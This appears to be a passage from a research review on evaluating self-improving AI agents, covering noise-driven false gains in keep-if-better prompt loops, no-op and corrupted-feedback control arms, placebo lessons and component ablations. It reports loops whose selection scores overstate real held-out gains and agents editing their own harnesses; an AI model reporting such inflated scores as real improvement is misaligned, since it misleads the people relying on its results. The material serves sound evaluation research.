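With four edits, 16 tasks and a success probability of 50%, σ is √(0.25/16) = 0.125, or 12.5 points. The average reported gain after one round is 1.16 × 12.5 = 14.5 points, and at least one useless edit outscores the original nearly three times out of four. If the loop runs for 20 rounds and stores each winning score without remeasuring it, its final score is the best of 81, and the average reported gain grows to about 30 points. Scoring on 256 tasks would cut the one-round gain to 3.6 points, because noise is inversely proportional to the square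 root of the number of tasks.

Real benchmarks are less noisy than this because they contain tasks that the agent always or never solves. If half of the 16 tasks are of this kind, the one-round gain is about 10 points.

An agent that gives the same answers every time would gain nothing from no-op edits. But luck in the choice of tasks can still make an edit that changes the agent's behaviour look better or worse than it is. An edit might fix 10% of all possible tasks and break another 10%, which makes it worthless on average, but on a particular set of 16 tasks it may fix three and break one. Hu and Tang's model also covers this kind of luck.

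### How far the winner's score overstates its gain

In each round of Hu and Tang's loops, a model writes four new versions of its current instruction. The measured gain of version k over the current instruction has three parts:

measured gain = Δ_k + c + η_k.

Δ_k is the true gain. The error c is the same for every version because the loop compares them all with one current instruction. If that instruction happens to do badly on the selection tasks, every new version looks better than it is. η_k is the luck of a single version. In the model, all three are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of s for the true gains and e for the individual luck.

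The measured gains in one round therefore have a spread of σ_w = √(s² + e²), and real differences account for a share h² = s²/σ_w² of their variance. For the version with the highest measured gain, the average overstatement is

(1 − h²) × σ_w × κ_K + (the average of c).

Here σ_w × κ_K is the winner's average lead over the mean of the K versions, and 1 − h² is the share of that lead due to luck. The average of c is zero if the loop draws new tasks, but may not be if it reuses old ones. In several of Hu and Tang's settings, s was about 7 points. If e is also 7 points, the winner leads the average version by about 10 points, and half of that lead is due to luck.

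If the edits do nothing, s and h² are zero, the whole lead is luck, and the formula gives κ_K × e. This differs from the no-op calculation above only because it describes the best edit before the loop compares it with the original.

The keep-if-better comparison adds a further bias when most edits do harm. Suppose an edit lowers accuracy by 5 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The loop accepts this edit about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured gain averages 2.6 points even though accuracy has fallen by 5.

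### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang ran these loops mainly with two small Qwen2.5 models. Each model both solved the tasks and rewrote the instruction. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Each loop started from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question.", and ran for 20 rounds on the same selection tasks. In each round the model received four of its failures and wrote four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction.

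In some exploratory runs, the researchers also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items. On TREC, at least three-quarters of the first rewrites improved on the starting sentence. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites helped, depending on the model and task, and rewrites lowered the score by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points.

The researchers wrote down their hypotheses before the main study, which had eight new runs per setting. The table shows average results, in points, for the ordinary keep-if-better rule.

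| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 selection items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Selection score above held-out score, 16 items | Selection score above held-out score, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

Banking77 is the clearest case of a false gain. With 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

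Two of the hypotheses were at least partly supported. The excess of the selection score shrank with more selection items, although on Banking77 the result just missed significance (p = 0.058). More items also led to larger real gains on TREC, but not on GSM8K. The other three hypotheses failed. The researchers expected loops with 16 items to damage the instruction on Banking77, as in their exploratory runs, but only four of the eight runs lost accuracy and the average loss was close to zero. They also expected two stricter acceptance rules to beat the ordinary one, and neither did.

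False gains also appear with newer models and better starting points. Hu and Tang restarted the loop with the newer Qwen3.5-4B and an instruction that was already competent. With 16 items, the reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Half of these runs are exploratory, because Hu and Tang decided on them after seeing the first results. GEPA, a program that evolves prompts, also overstated its gains. When it started from an optimised prompt and used 16 validation items, the reported gain was 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

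### What stricter acceptance achieved

The natural remedy is to require more evidence before keeping an edit. Hu and Tang tried three ways to do this. The first was McNemar's test, a standard significance test that counts only the items on which two versions' results differ. The second was a Bayes gate, in which they used pilot runs to estimate how often edits help and discounted the measured gains accordingly. The third was select-then-confirm, in which they chose the best version on half of the items and kept it only if it also won on the other half.

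With 16 items, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below the ordinary rule in held-out accuracy (standard error 1.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below it (standard error 1.2). McNemar's test did much worse on TREC, losing 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. Sixteen items are too few to prove most real improvements, so a strict test rejects them along with the false ones.

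The strict rules did help with single decisions on new items, where the ordinary rule lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision and the Bayes gate did 0.77 points better. Hu and Tang suggest that reusing items makes the ordinary rule stricter over time, because a lucky winner sets a high score that later versions must beat without the same luck, an effect they call lock-in. In their fully scored runs, the share of rewrites that beat the current instruction on the selection items fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. But the share with a clear held-out improvement fell almost as fast, from 32% to 2.3%, so the loops may simply have run out of good edits.

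*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports more favourable results for strict acceptance. Its loops used similar Qwen models and reused 40 selection questions. In one experiment, where there was no large improvement to find, the ordinary keep-if-better rule kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement on 120 new questions. The weakest model lost 4.9 points. A sequential test that kept an edit only after strong evidence accepted fewer than one edit per run and left accuracy roughly unchanged. In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction whose removal brought a large gain, and the test accepted only that removal.

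The two studies differ in what improvements the editor could find. A strict rule is safe when there is only noise or one obvious fix, but it misses useful edits when there are several moderate improvements, as on TREC. With the settings in *PACE*, an edit needs at least eight more wins than losses, which is rare with 16 items. Many of the "false" edits were harmless, since the definition includes edits with no effect. With the largest model, every accepted edit was false by this definition, yet accuracy did not change.

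Strict acceptance rules can offer guarantees that the ordinary keep-if-better rule lacks. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound on the chance of adopting an edit that doesn't help. Their rule requires the improvement on failed tasks to outweigh the possible losses on tasks the agent already solved. However, it needs new reference data after every adoption, which few loops have.

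### What happens when a loop accepts every edit

Selection inflates scores, but it can also produce a real gain when most edits are harmful. In the fully scored runs on TREC, only 8% to 20% of the smaller model's later rewrites helped, yet its loops with 256 items gained 24.2 points on held-out questions, with about half of that gain coming after the first round. A simulation of the DGM by He had shown that selection can produce real gains even when the average edit has no effect.

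An accept-everything arm tests how much a loop depends on selection. It uses the same editor and tasks as the keep-if-better arm, but every edit becomes the starting point for the next one. Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scale and Selection*, compared the two using a coding agent that controls a simulated robot arm through a 3D interface in a browser. In each round, an editor read the records of a fixed batch of attempts and changed the harness once. GPT-5.6 Sol was both editor and solver. The keep-if-better arm kept an edit only if it raised the number of successes on the same batch.

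| Attempts per round | Accept everything: training success | Keep if better: training success | Keep if better: held-out success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% → 0% | 20% → 40% | 47% |
| 10 | 30% → 10% | 30% → 70% | 54% |
| 20 | 40% → 15% | 40% → 55% | 51% |
| 100 | 42% → 38% | 41% → 60% | 67% |

The starting harness solved 51% of the held-out attempts, which came from different tasks. The keep-if-better loops ran for 30 rounds. The researchers stopped the accept-everything loops after 10 rounds with the largest batch and 20 with the others.

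With 100 attempts per round, the accept-everything loop's success rate rose to 47% in round 5 and fell to 34% by round 8. With 5 attempts per round, it fell from 40% to zero, or from two successes to none. No single drop is conclusive, because each loop ran only once, but success fell at every batch size.

With 100 attempts per round, the keep-if-better loop rejected 22 of its 30 edits and gained 16 points on new tasks. The editor's own judgement was evidently not enough, and the loop needed the success detectors that people had written for the tasks. With smaller batches, the same rule mostly kept edits that had scored well by luck. Ten attempts per round produced the highest training score, 70%, but only 54% on held-out tasks.

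Each decision to accept or reject a harness was only weakly informative. In a sample of 20 evolved harnesses from all batch sizes, the accepted ones averaged 54.0% on held-out tasks and the rejected ones 50.9%. Selection seems to work here through many such decisions, so it needs enough attempts and rounds.

Accepting everything is not always harmful. In the DGM's no-archive run, where every working child replaced its parent, the score hardly changed. In Xu's same-model loops, GPT-5.6 Sol improved its own harness over five rounds without selection by score. But the robot loop with the largest batch also improved for five rounds before it declined, so a short accept-everything arm may end before the damage appears.

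### Repeated runs and task order

Even a loop without selection can give a different result each time it runs. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that let a web-browsing agent write down lessons after each task and reuse them later. Agent Workflow Memory stores procedures from successful attempts, while ReasoningBank stores lessons from both successes and failures. The agent ran on GPT-5-mini, and the researchers repeated each complete run three times.

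Agents with memory had a higher standard deviation between runs than the same agents without it in 17 of 24 comparisons, a lower one in five and an equal one in two. On 180 tasks involving the software platform GitLab, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, so the individual increases are uncertain, but the overall trend toward more variation is fairly clear.

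Early accidents seem to be one cause of the variation between runs. When a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated a distance with the haversine formula, which gives the straight-line distance over the Earth's surface. Some of these estimates counted as correct, so the agent saved the trick and reused it on later tasks. Runs in which this happened early used the formula more often. Scoring the final agent many times would not reveal this variation, because it arises during the loop.

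The order of the tasks mattered too. WebArena's default order starts with easier tasks. The agent without memory solved about 75% at the beginning and less than 40% after the first 150 tasks. In this order, the agent with ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points higher overall than the one without memory, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.23). In random orders, it scored 4.5 points lower. On a second benchmark, ReasoningBank was less sensitive to the order.

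An easy-to-hard order is a form of outside help, even if the benchmark's builders didn't intend it. Ye and colleagues recommend reporting several runs and random orders. They also gave the memory writer more information, including the grading rules and error messages from the websites. This recovered 31% of the loss in the shuffled orders, but the agent still did worse than it did without memory.

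### How to run a no-op arm

In a no-op arm, a script replaces the editor and adds blank lines or comments to the agent's code. The script should change whitespace only where it won't reach the model, because extra spaces in a prompt may change the model's answers. The experimenters must also turn off any reuse of stored results. Hu and Tang's software, for example, saved the answer for each pair of instruction and task, so an unchanged instruction would always have received the same score within a run.

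Everything else in the no-op arm stays the same as in the real loop: the number of edits per round, the selection tasks, the acceptance rule, the number of rounds and how the final score is reported. Real edits sometimes break the agent, but no-op edits never do, so the script should discard edits at random at the same rate. Otherwise, the no-op arm has more versions to select from, which inflates the measured effect of luck. The no-op arm's held-out gain should be close to zero, so measuring it also checks the evaluation.

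Running the full arm takes as much scoring as the real loop. It takes less scoring to evaluate the unchanged agent perhaps 20 times, record the result on each task, and simulate thousands of no-op loops from those records. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) does the first part of this by scoring the unchanged harness several times before the search. It uses the variation as a noise band, and its loop rejects any edit that scores below the best so far by more than this band. However, the band describes the noise in a single score, and the best of 80 no-op edits would typically score more than two standard deviations above the true value.

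One no-op run is not enough to establish how large false gains can be. Xu and colleagues scored an untrained model twice, and it appeared to solve 7 of 25 problems it had failed in all 128 earlier attempts. Requiring two correct answers instead of one removed all seven false gains. But across 110 such comparisons, the stricter rule still produced false gains on 5.8% of the problems. Although the model always chose its most likely words, their single-answer scores varied between runs, mainly because many requests ran at once. Running one request at a time reduced the number of results that changed between runs from 16 of 200 to 4.

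A no-op arm measures the luck in rerunning the same agent, but not the luck in edits that happen to suit the selection tasks. In the main study by Hu and Tang, repeated runs of the starting instruction on TREC changed the result on at most 1.5% of items. A no-op arm would have shown almost no gain there, although the selection scores of the real loops were about 17 points too high.

Only tasks outside the loop can detect both kinds of luck. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 selection items, scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points, so measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred items.

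## Editors given wrong, irrelevant or placeholder feedback

An agent can improve on unused tasks for reasons unrelated to its experience. To test for this, experimenters keep the editor, budget and selection rule the same and corrupt only the evidence that the editor reads. If the gain remains, the loop did not need that evidence. Results so far are mixed. Prompt optimisation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked about as well with wrong answer keys as with right ones, but a small model that rewrote its own instructions did much worse when it saw no failures. Evidence seems to help most when many failures share a cause that the editor can fix.

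### What this control tests

Experience affects the score in two steps. First, the editor writes a change based on transcripts and grades, and then the solver uses that change on later tasks. Corrupting the editor's evidence tests the first step, while replacing the finished lessons with other text tests the second.

Each kind of corrupted feedback removes different information. A transcript with a wrong answer key still shows how the agent works and where it gives up. A failure from an unrelated task removes that information but still shows the editor what a failure looks like. Placeholder text removes both and keeps only the prompt's length, which helps control for the possibility that extra text can change a model's behaviour regardless of its content.

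In most of these experiments, the selection step still uses true scores, so some experience enters the loop even when the editor's evidence is worthless. If a gain survives, experimenters can therefore rule out only the corrupted evidence as its cause.

### Prompt optimisation with a wrong answer key

The best-known experiment is in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve its own prompt. In each of ten rounds, the model answered three practice questions, compared its answers with the key and rewrote the prompt. The test questions covered graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), arithmetic with invented operators, and puzzles about who is telling the truth (Web of Lies).

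In the wrong-key arm, the researchers replaced every correct answer with the next option on the science questions, a random answer on the puzzles, and the true result plus a random number between −10 and 10 in arithmetic. They ran 30 trials of each version that always replaced the old prompt with the new one, and five of each version that replaced it only if the best of three new prompts beat it on validation questions.

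Accuracy did not fall significantly in any of the twelve comparisons between a right and a wrong key (the smallest p-value was 0.20). With 30 trials per arm, the test would detect a loss of 0.8 standard deviations 79% of the time, but a loss of 0.5 only about 36% of the time. With five trials, it would miss even the 0.8 loss almost nine times in ten. The result is therefore good evidence against a large effect of wrong answers, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

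Removing the key lowered accuracy compared with a correct key, but only on Web of Lies (p of about 0.002 or lower in the 30-trial arms). One of the best prompts for these puzzles suggests how a wrong key could still help. It came from a run in which a second copy of the model judged the answers in place of the key. The solver answered "unknown" for all three people in one puzzle, and the judge ruled that all three were telling the truth, although one person's status was impossible to determine. The editor concluded that such puzzles always have definite answers and told the solver never to accept "unknown" prematurely. The rule is false, but it raised accuracy because the model answers "unknown" far too often. A random key could lead the editor to the same rule whenever the key gives a definite answer.

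Melcer and colleagues believe that most gains come from general advice of this kind, such as reasoning step by step, answering in the right format or staying within the length limit. Two further arms, neither of which used data, partly support this. Asking the model to rephrase its prompt produced no gain, but asking it to improve the prompt raised accuracy on the science and arithmetic questions. Optimisation with feedback still did better than asking for an improved prompt on all three datasets in the 30-trial arms, so the practice questions did contribute something.

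That contribution may well have been experience. In the wrong-key arm, the editor still read real questions and the solver's real answers, and only the verdicts were false. The experiment shows that the verdicts didn't need to be right, but it doesn't show that the agent's experience made no difference.

A wrong key also makes nearly every answer look like a failure, which may help the editor. *STEVE* (2026), another study of prompt optimisation, found that feedback on failed questions improved prompts much more than feedback on correct answers, which acted like random changes. Perhaps an editor needs to see apparent failures, even if the answers were correct.

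True answers may matter more for selection. In one of six exploratory comparisons, also replacing the validation key with a wrong one lowered final accuracy on arithmetic (p = 0.024).

### Edits that repair one failure and break other answers

Rong He, whose re-analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) found no sign that edits targeted the failures that prompted them, also ran two controlled studies with small models. In the first, Qwen3-4B answered 180 reasoning questions using a short set of instructions and then rewrote the instructions itself. It scored 79.4% with a clean version of the instructions and 53.3% with a version containing planted errors, such as a rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten.

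The editor saw one failed question with its correct answer, only the name of a weak category, or nothing. The table gives the average score change in points, with the number of edits in brackets.

| What the editor saw | Clean instructions | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| One failure and its correct answer | −19.0 (27) | +5.4 (28) |
| The name of a weak category | −38.4 (6) | −1.2 (6) |
| Nothing | −35.4 (3) | −12.4 (4) |

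The edits did respond to the failure. On the clean instructions, they repaired the question shown 52% of the time and the other failures 27% of the time. But they also broke many answers that had been right. The change in score is

(failures repaired − correct answers broken) / number of questions,

which for the clean instructions was about (10 − 44)/180, or −19 points, and for the planted errors about (21 − 11)/180, or a little over +5. An edit that repairs only the question it was shown gains 1/180, or 0.6 points. It loses more than that if it breaks just 1% of the 143 answers that the clean instructions got right.

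Much of the damage came from cut-off or misformatted answers and had little to do with reasoning. The clean instructions told the model to keep its reasoning short and to end with a line in a fixed format, and most edits rewrote that line. In 58% of the broken answers, the model ran out of space, used another format or left out the answer line. More lenient scoring roughly halved the loss, to 9.8 points.

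Editors without failure feedback did about twice as much damage as the 19-point loss seen with it, so that loss doesn't suggest that the feedback is harmful. With the planted errors, seeing a failure turned a loss into a gain. The arms without a failure contain only three to six edits each, so the sizes of these differences are rough.

The editor could also misread a true failure. One planted rule told the solver to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the key had "5". In six of twelve such cases, the editor concluded that the solver had not followed the rule. None of the twelve edits fixed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

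### The same target with different feedback

The second study made a stricter comparison by keeping the target failure fixed and varying only the feedback. The editor saw either the target failure, another failure from the same category, or one from a different category. The study set its hypotheses in advance, scored every edit on 240 held-out questions, and prevented the editor from changing the answer format.

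Qwen3-4B repaired the target failure 20.0 points more often when shown that failure than when shown another from the same category (95% interval 8.5 to 31.8). For Phi-4-mini, a model of similar size, the difference was 6.7 points and not significant (−0.6 to 14.0).

Repairing the target did not reliably help on held-out questions. Qwen's edits lowered held-out accuracy by 0.2 to 1.0 points when the instructions were clean and raised it by 2.2 to 4.4 points when they contained the planted rounding rule. Eight-round loops followed the same pattern, gaining 13 to 15 points with the planted rule and almost nothing without it. These loops always used the agent's real failures, so they don't test whether relevant feedback matters more over many rounds.

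Telling the editor which component to change can replace much of the evidence it would otherwise get from failures. When the experimenter let Qwen edit only the arithmetic section of the instructions, its edits fixed 65% of the held-out questions that the rounding rule had made it get wrong, even though the failure it was shown came from another category. When Qwen had the same feedback but could rewrite all the instructions, its edits fixed 8%.

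One agent queried a simulated shop database through editable helper code, so several failures could share a cause. One planted bug, for example, made the agent read only the first page of a customer's orders. Showing the editor a different failure from the same family of questions was as useful as showing it the target failure, while a failure from another family led to far fewer repairs. The agent also had natural faults, such as comparing dollars with cents. With no planted bugs, editors that saw a relevant failure and were told which helper to change raised held-out accuracy by 9.8 points. Failures therefore also share causes outside artificial set-ups, although here too the experimenter's knowledge of the fault helped.

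### Stored lessons that the solver ignores

Even a well-founded lesson doesn't help if the solver doesn't act on it. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) experimented with 13 models, altering the agents' stored experience but leaving the models unchanged. They distinguish raw experience (full records of earlier successful attempts) from condensed experience (short lessons that a model has drawn from such records).

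The researchers emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They emptied the lessons, garbled them, or replaced them with irrelevant sentences ("Art expresses human creativity and emotion") or strings of symbols. In each case they kept the surrounding text, including the sentence that introduces the material as useful experience.

Agents that had both raw records and lessons from experience usually did much worse when the raw records were empty or irrelevant, while changing the lessons made little difference. This held for household tasks, web shopping and several kinds of question, and newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 showed similar patterns.

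ReasoningBank stores only lessons. Deleting them lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant sentences or symbols had little effect and sometimes helped slightly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gain may come from the presence of a block of text rather than its content, which would be a placebo effect. Small differences here are uncertain, though, because repeated runs of ReasoningBank can differ by several points.

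The garbled lessons are also a weaker control than the irrelevant sentences or the symbols. In the published example, tags such as "CORRUPTED" replace a few words, but the advice remains easy to follow. An agent that did equally well with the garbled lessons may therefore have understood them.

On some tasks, neither kind of experience mattered. An agent using Qwen3-32B scored 62% on one set of questions that require combining several facts, and between 63% and 65% under all seven alterations. Each score is based on 100 questions, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The model probably knew enough to answer without help.

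Lessons can also mislead. The researchers looked at web tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed with them. For two Qwen models, the lesson distracted the agent from its goal in 61% to 87% of these failures, depending on the website. Gemini 2.5 Flash more often relied on outdated assumptions about a page or drew a conclusion without checking it.

### Placeholders that keep the length

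An editor that reads full records gets more information, but also a longer prompt. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of the two in *MetaShare*. Their system builds on Hyperagents and stores a short description of every change to the agent, along with the change's effect on the score. Before each new edit, the editor sees up to five changes that helped and five that didn't.

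In the control, the researchers shuffled the descriptions among the unsuccessful changes, so each appeared next to another change's result. The number of entries, their format and their typical length stayed the same. The table gives median accuracy on the Polyglot coding benchmark over five runs.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.45 |
| Shuffled failure records | 0.38 |
| No auditor | 0.30 |
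| No shared memory, same number of proposals | 0.28 |

Bhutani and colleagues conclude that the editor uses the content of the failure records, because shuffling them lowered performance by 7 points. But the shuffle removed very little content. Every description still referred to a change that had failed to help, so the warning remained correct and only its exact score and origin were wrong. In one run they describe in detail, the first 19 changes all had an effect of exactly zero, so shuffling their descriptions would have changed only the origin labels.

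A change of model more likely explains the gap. In the full system, the editor learned to switch the solver from o3-mini to GPT-4o-mini. With o3-mini throughout, the full system scored 0.34, below the shuffled arm. The 7-point gap may therefore reflect how often, or how early, the editor switched models in each arm.

The idea to switch models came from the auditor, a separate model with a human-written prompt that lists kinds of change the loop hasn't tried. Removing the auditor lowered performance by 15 points, and the researchers attribute 11 of those points to the model switch. The loop can't edit the auditor, so this share of the gain looks more like outside help than self-improvement.

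Results on paper review are easier to interpret. With three proposals per round in both arms, adding the shared memory raised validation accuracy from 0.72 to 0.78, and the auditor raised it further to 0.83. With one proposal per round, adding failure records to a memory of successes had raised it from 0.69 to 0.73. These scores come from the same tasks used to choose the best agent, and the paper review experiment had no shuffled arm, so the results show that the memory helped but not that the content of the failures did.

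*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) uses a cleaner placeholder in an experiment on instructions. The researchers added a statement of about 135 words to the instruction file of a coding agent running on Claude Opus 5. One version favoured bold changes, another favoured caution, and a placebo with the same layout had 132 words about such things as winter coastlines and "the smell of rain on warm stone". A fourth version said in one sentence that the agent had no values. The agent then improved a program over 15 rounds, with ten runs of each version on each of six tasks.

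The researchers measured differences with Cliff's δ, the chance that a run with the statement beats a run without values minus the chance of the reverse. Over all tasks, δ was significant for boldness (+0.38) and caution (−0.27) but not for the placebo (−0.06, p = 0.355). The placebo scored lower on the game 2048 (p = 0.037), but with six tasks, at least one significant result would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

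These statements came from people, not from the agent's experience. The experiment shows that a few human-written sentences can change what a loop achieves, and that their length does not explain the effect. Placeholder text made no difference to Claude Opus 5 here, but seemed to help the agents that used ReasoningBank. An experiment therefore needs both a placeholder arm and an arm with no text.

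### When evidence makes a difference

Differences between the tasks explain some of the apparent conflict between these findings. Evidence adds little when general advice is enough, as with Claude's tendency to answer "unknown", or when the model can already do the task. It should add more when the failures reveal something specific that affects many tasks and that the editor would not have guessed. The planted rounding rule and the faults in the shop agent are examples. The planted fact in the eight-language experiments was also specific, but the solver rarely needed a record of it.

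The form of the evidence also matters. *Meta-Harness* (2026) compared editors that saw earlier scores, scores with summaries, or full transcripts. The resulting harnesses had median accuracies of 34.6%, 34.9% and 50.0%, respectively, on a text classification task. Summaries added almost nothing, much as condensed lessons added little for the solvers that Zhao and colleagues tested. The advantage of full transcripts may also help explain the DGM's result, since its coding agent never saw the failures. But the *Meta-Harness* comparison removed the transcripts without replacing them, so it can't show whether an unrelated agent's transcripts would have worked as well.

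Other experiments change too much at once. In *Meta-RTL* (2026), a system for optimising chip designs, an evolved harness scored 0.266 on unseen designs, while the best of 16 harnesses that the same model wrote independently scored 0.105. The independent attempts had no access to earlier records and couldn't build on earlier code, so either difference could explain the gap.

Null results from small models need particular care, because the model may be unable to use good evidence. *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (2026) compares lessons that a teacher model wrote for a fixed Qwen3.5-9B agent with and without access to the agent's failure records. On a customer-service benchmark, only two of 12 candidate lessons passed a strict test. On a tool-calling benchmark, no lesson based on the records passed, and one written without them passed but did not help on held-out tasks. The lessons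 may have been poor, but the small agent may also have failed to follow good ones, as weak solvers did in the grid of seven editors.

Stronger models sometimes respond to content that weaker ones miss. Liang and colleagues found that the advantage of boldness over caution persisted on Claude Sonnet but disappeared on the smaller Haiku. Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-6-Sol worked out hidden rules from feedback, while GPT-6-Luna recorded the feedback without working out the rules. Corrupted evidence might therefore harm an editor like Sol much more than Qwen3-4B.

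The effect could also go the other way, because a stronger model already knows more of the general advice and may write most of it down without seeing any failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a long, detailed prompt in the first round and improved little over the next 99. Zhao and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones didn't rely more on lessons. Model size alone therefore doesn't predict the result of a corrupted-evidence arm, and a result from one model is weak evidence about others.

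## Removing the components that an agent added to itself

To find out which edits raised the score, experimenters take parts out of the evolved harness, or add them to the starting harness one at a time. Corrupting the editor's feedback tests only whether the loop needed that evidence. In one such test of components on Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), stored lessons gave the largest gain, but the differences were small compared with the noise. Removing a part also can't show whose idea it was, and some edits that look like discoveries extend something people had already written into the starting harness.

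### Edits with predictions attached

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) split the harness into seven types of component, each in its own files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that runs between the model's steps), skills, sub-agent settings and long-term memory. The starting harness, or seed, has a short prompt and a shell tool. GPT-5.4 solves the tasks, analyses the transcripts and edits the harness, using a higher reasoning setting for editing than for solving. The editor saves each change separately, so the loop can undo one without affecting the others.

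With each change, the editor records the failures that prompted it, their suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break. In the next round, the system runs all the tasks again, compares the results with these predictions and reverts changes that did not work.

In one task, the agent correctly rendered the required image and saved it to a file, then deleted the file while tidying up. The prompt already included advice against destroying finished work. The editor added a firmer rule and changed the shell tool, which now records the files involved in a successful final check and blocks commands that would delete them. The agent failed both attempts at this task before these changes and passed both afterwards.

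Over ten rounds, the harness's score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, or 13 more successes in 178 attempts. The human-built Codex scored 71.9%. But 77.0% was the highest score of the run, and it was measured on the same tasks that guided the edits. If single runs vary by about 3 points, as *Beneath the Surface* found on this benchmark, the highest score among ten equally good harnesses would be about 3 points above their true success rate.

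Later tests of the same harness avoid this selection effect. On the same tasks, the harness raised scores by 5.1 to 10.1 points for models from three other families and by 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 at two other reasoning settings. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, but the agent used 12% fewer tokens.

### How often the predictions came true

Lin and colleagues compared the predictions with the results over nine rounds. The "random" columns show what guessing would achieve.

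| What the editor predicted | Predictions that came true | Random | Actual changes it had predicted | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks it would fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks it would break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

They conclude that the editor targets its fixes well but cannot predict which tasks those fixes will break. Of the 43 tasks it said might break, five did, and so did 40 others it had not named.

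The comparison with guessing overstates how well the editor predicts fixes. The figures for random guessing appear to assume guesses among all 89 tasks, since five tasks broke per round on average and 5/89 is 5.6%. But an edit can only fix a task that the agent has failed, and the editor knows which tasks those are. The agent failed about a quarter of its attempts, and about six tasks per round were fixed, so guessing among the failed tasks would be right roughly a fifth of the time. The editor's 33.7% is less than twice as good as that, rather than five times. By the same standard, its predictions of damage are about one and a half times as good as guessing, so the two kinds of prediction differ much less in quality than they appear to in the table. He's measure of directedness for the DGM avoids this problem.

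A correct prediction also doesn't prove that the edit caused the fix. Some failed tasks succeed on the next attempt by luck, and each round tests several edits together.

### Adding a part and deleting a part

There are two kinds of component knockout. Experimenters can delete one part from the final harness and measure the loss, which shows whether the finished harness still depends on it. Or they can add one part to the seed and measure the gain, which shows what the part achieves alone. The two measurements can differ greatly. In the invented example below, a loop adds parts A and B, and the score rises from 40 to 50.

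| | Parts that overlap | Parts that need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 40 | 40 |
| Seed with A | 48 | 41 |
| Seed with B | 46 | 40 |
| Seed with both | 50 | 50 |
| Gain from adding A, B | 8, 6 | 1, 0 |
| Loss from deleting A, B | 4, 2 | 10, 9 |
| Average of the two for A, B | 6, 4 | 5.5, 4.5 |

An agent might add two reminders to test its code. Either one alone produces most of the gain, so deleting one reduces the gain only slightly. The agent might instead add a new tool and an instruction that explains how to use it. Either one alone achieves almost nothing, so deleting one removes nearly the whole gain.

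The last row is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. It takes every order in which the parts could join the seed, records how much the score rises when a given part joins, and averages these increases. For part i out of n parts, the formula is

φ(i) = the average over all n! orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where S is the set of parts that joined before i and v is the score of the seed with those parts. The values always add up to the total gain, here 10 points, whereas the losses from deletion add up to 6 in one case and 19 in the other.

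The Shapley value still needs to be read alongside the separate scores. If two parts are exact copies, each gets half the credit, which doesn't show that deleting one would change nothing.

### What the AHE ablation measured

Lin and colleagues ran the second kind of knockout, adding four evolved parts to the seed one at a time. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Harness | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
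|---|---|---|
| Seed | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| Seed with evolved memory | 75.3 | 63.3 |
| Seed with evolved tools | 73.0 | 46.7 |
| Seed with evolved middleware | 71.9 | 50.0 |
| Seed with evolved system prompt | 67.4 | 46.7 |
| Full evolved harness | 77.0 | 53.3 |

They conclude that the gain comes from memory, tools and middleware, not from the system prompt. They also argue that the components interfere with each other, because the three positive gains add up to 11.1 points but the full harness gained only 7.3. Memory, middleware and the system prompt all direct the agent to check its work before finishing, so an agent with all three may waste steps on repeated checks.

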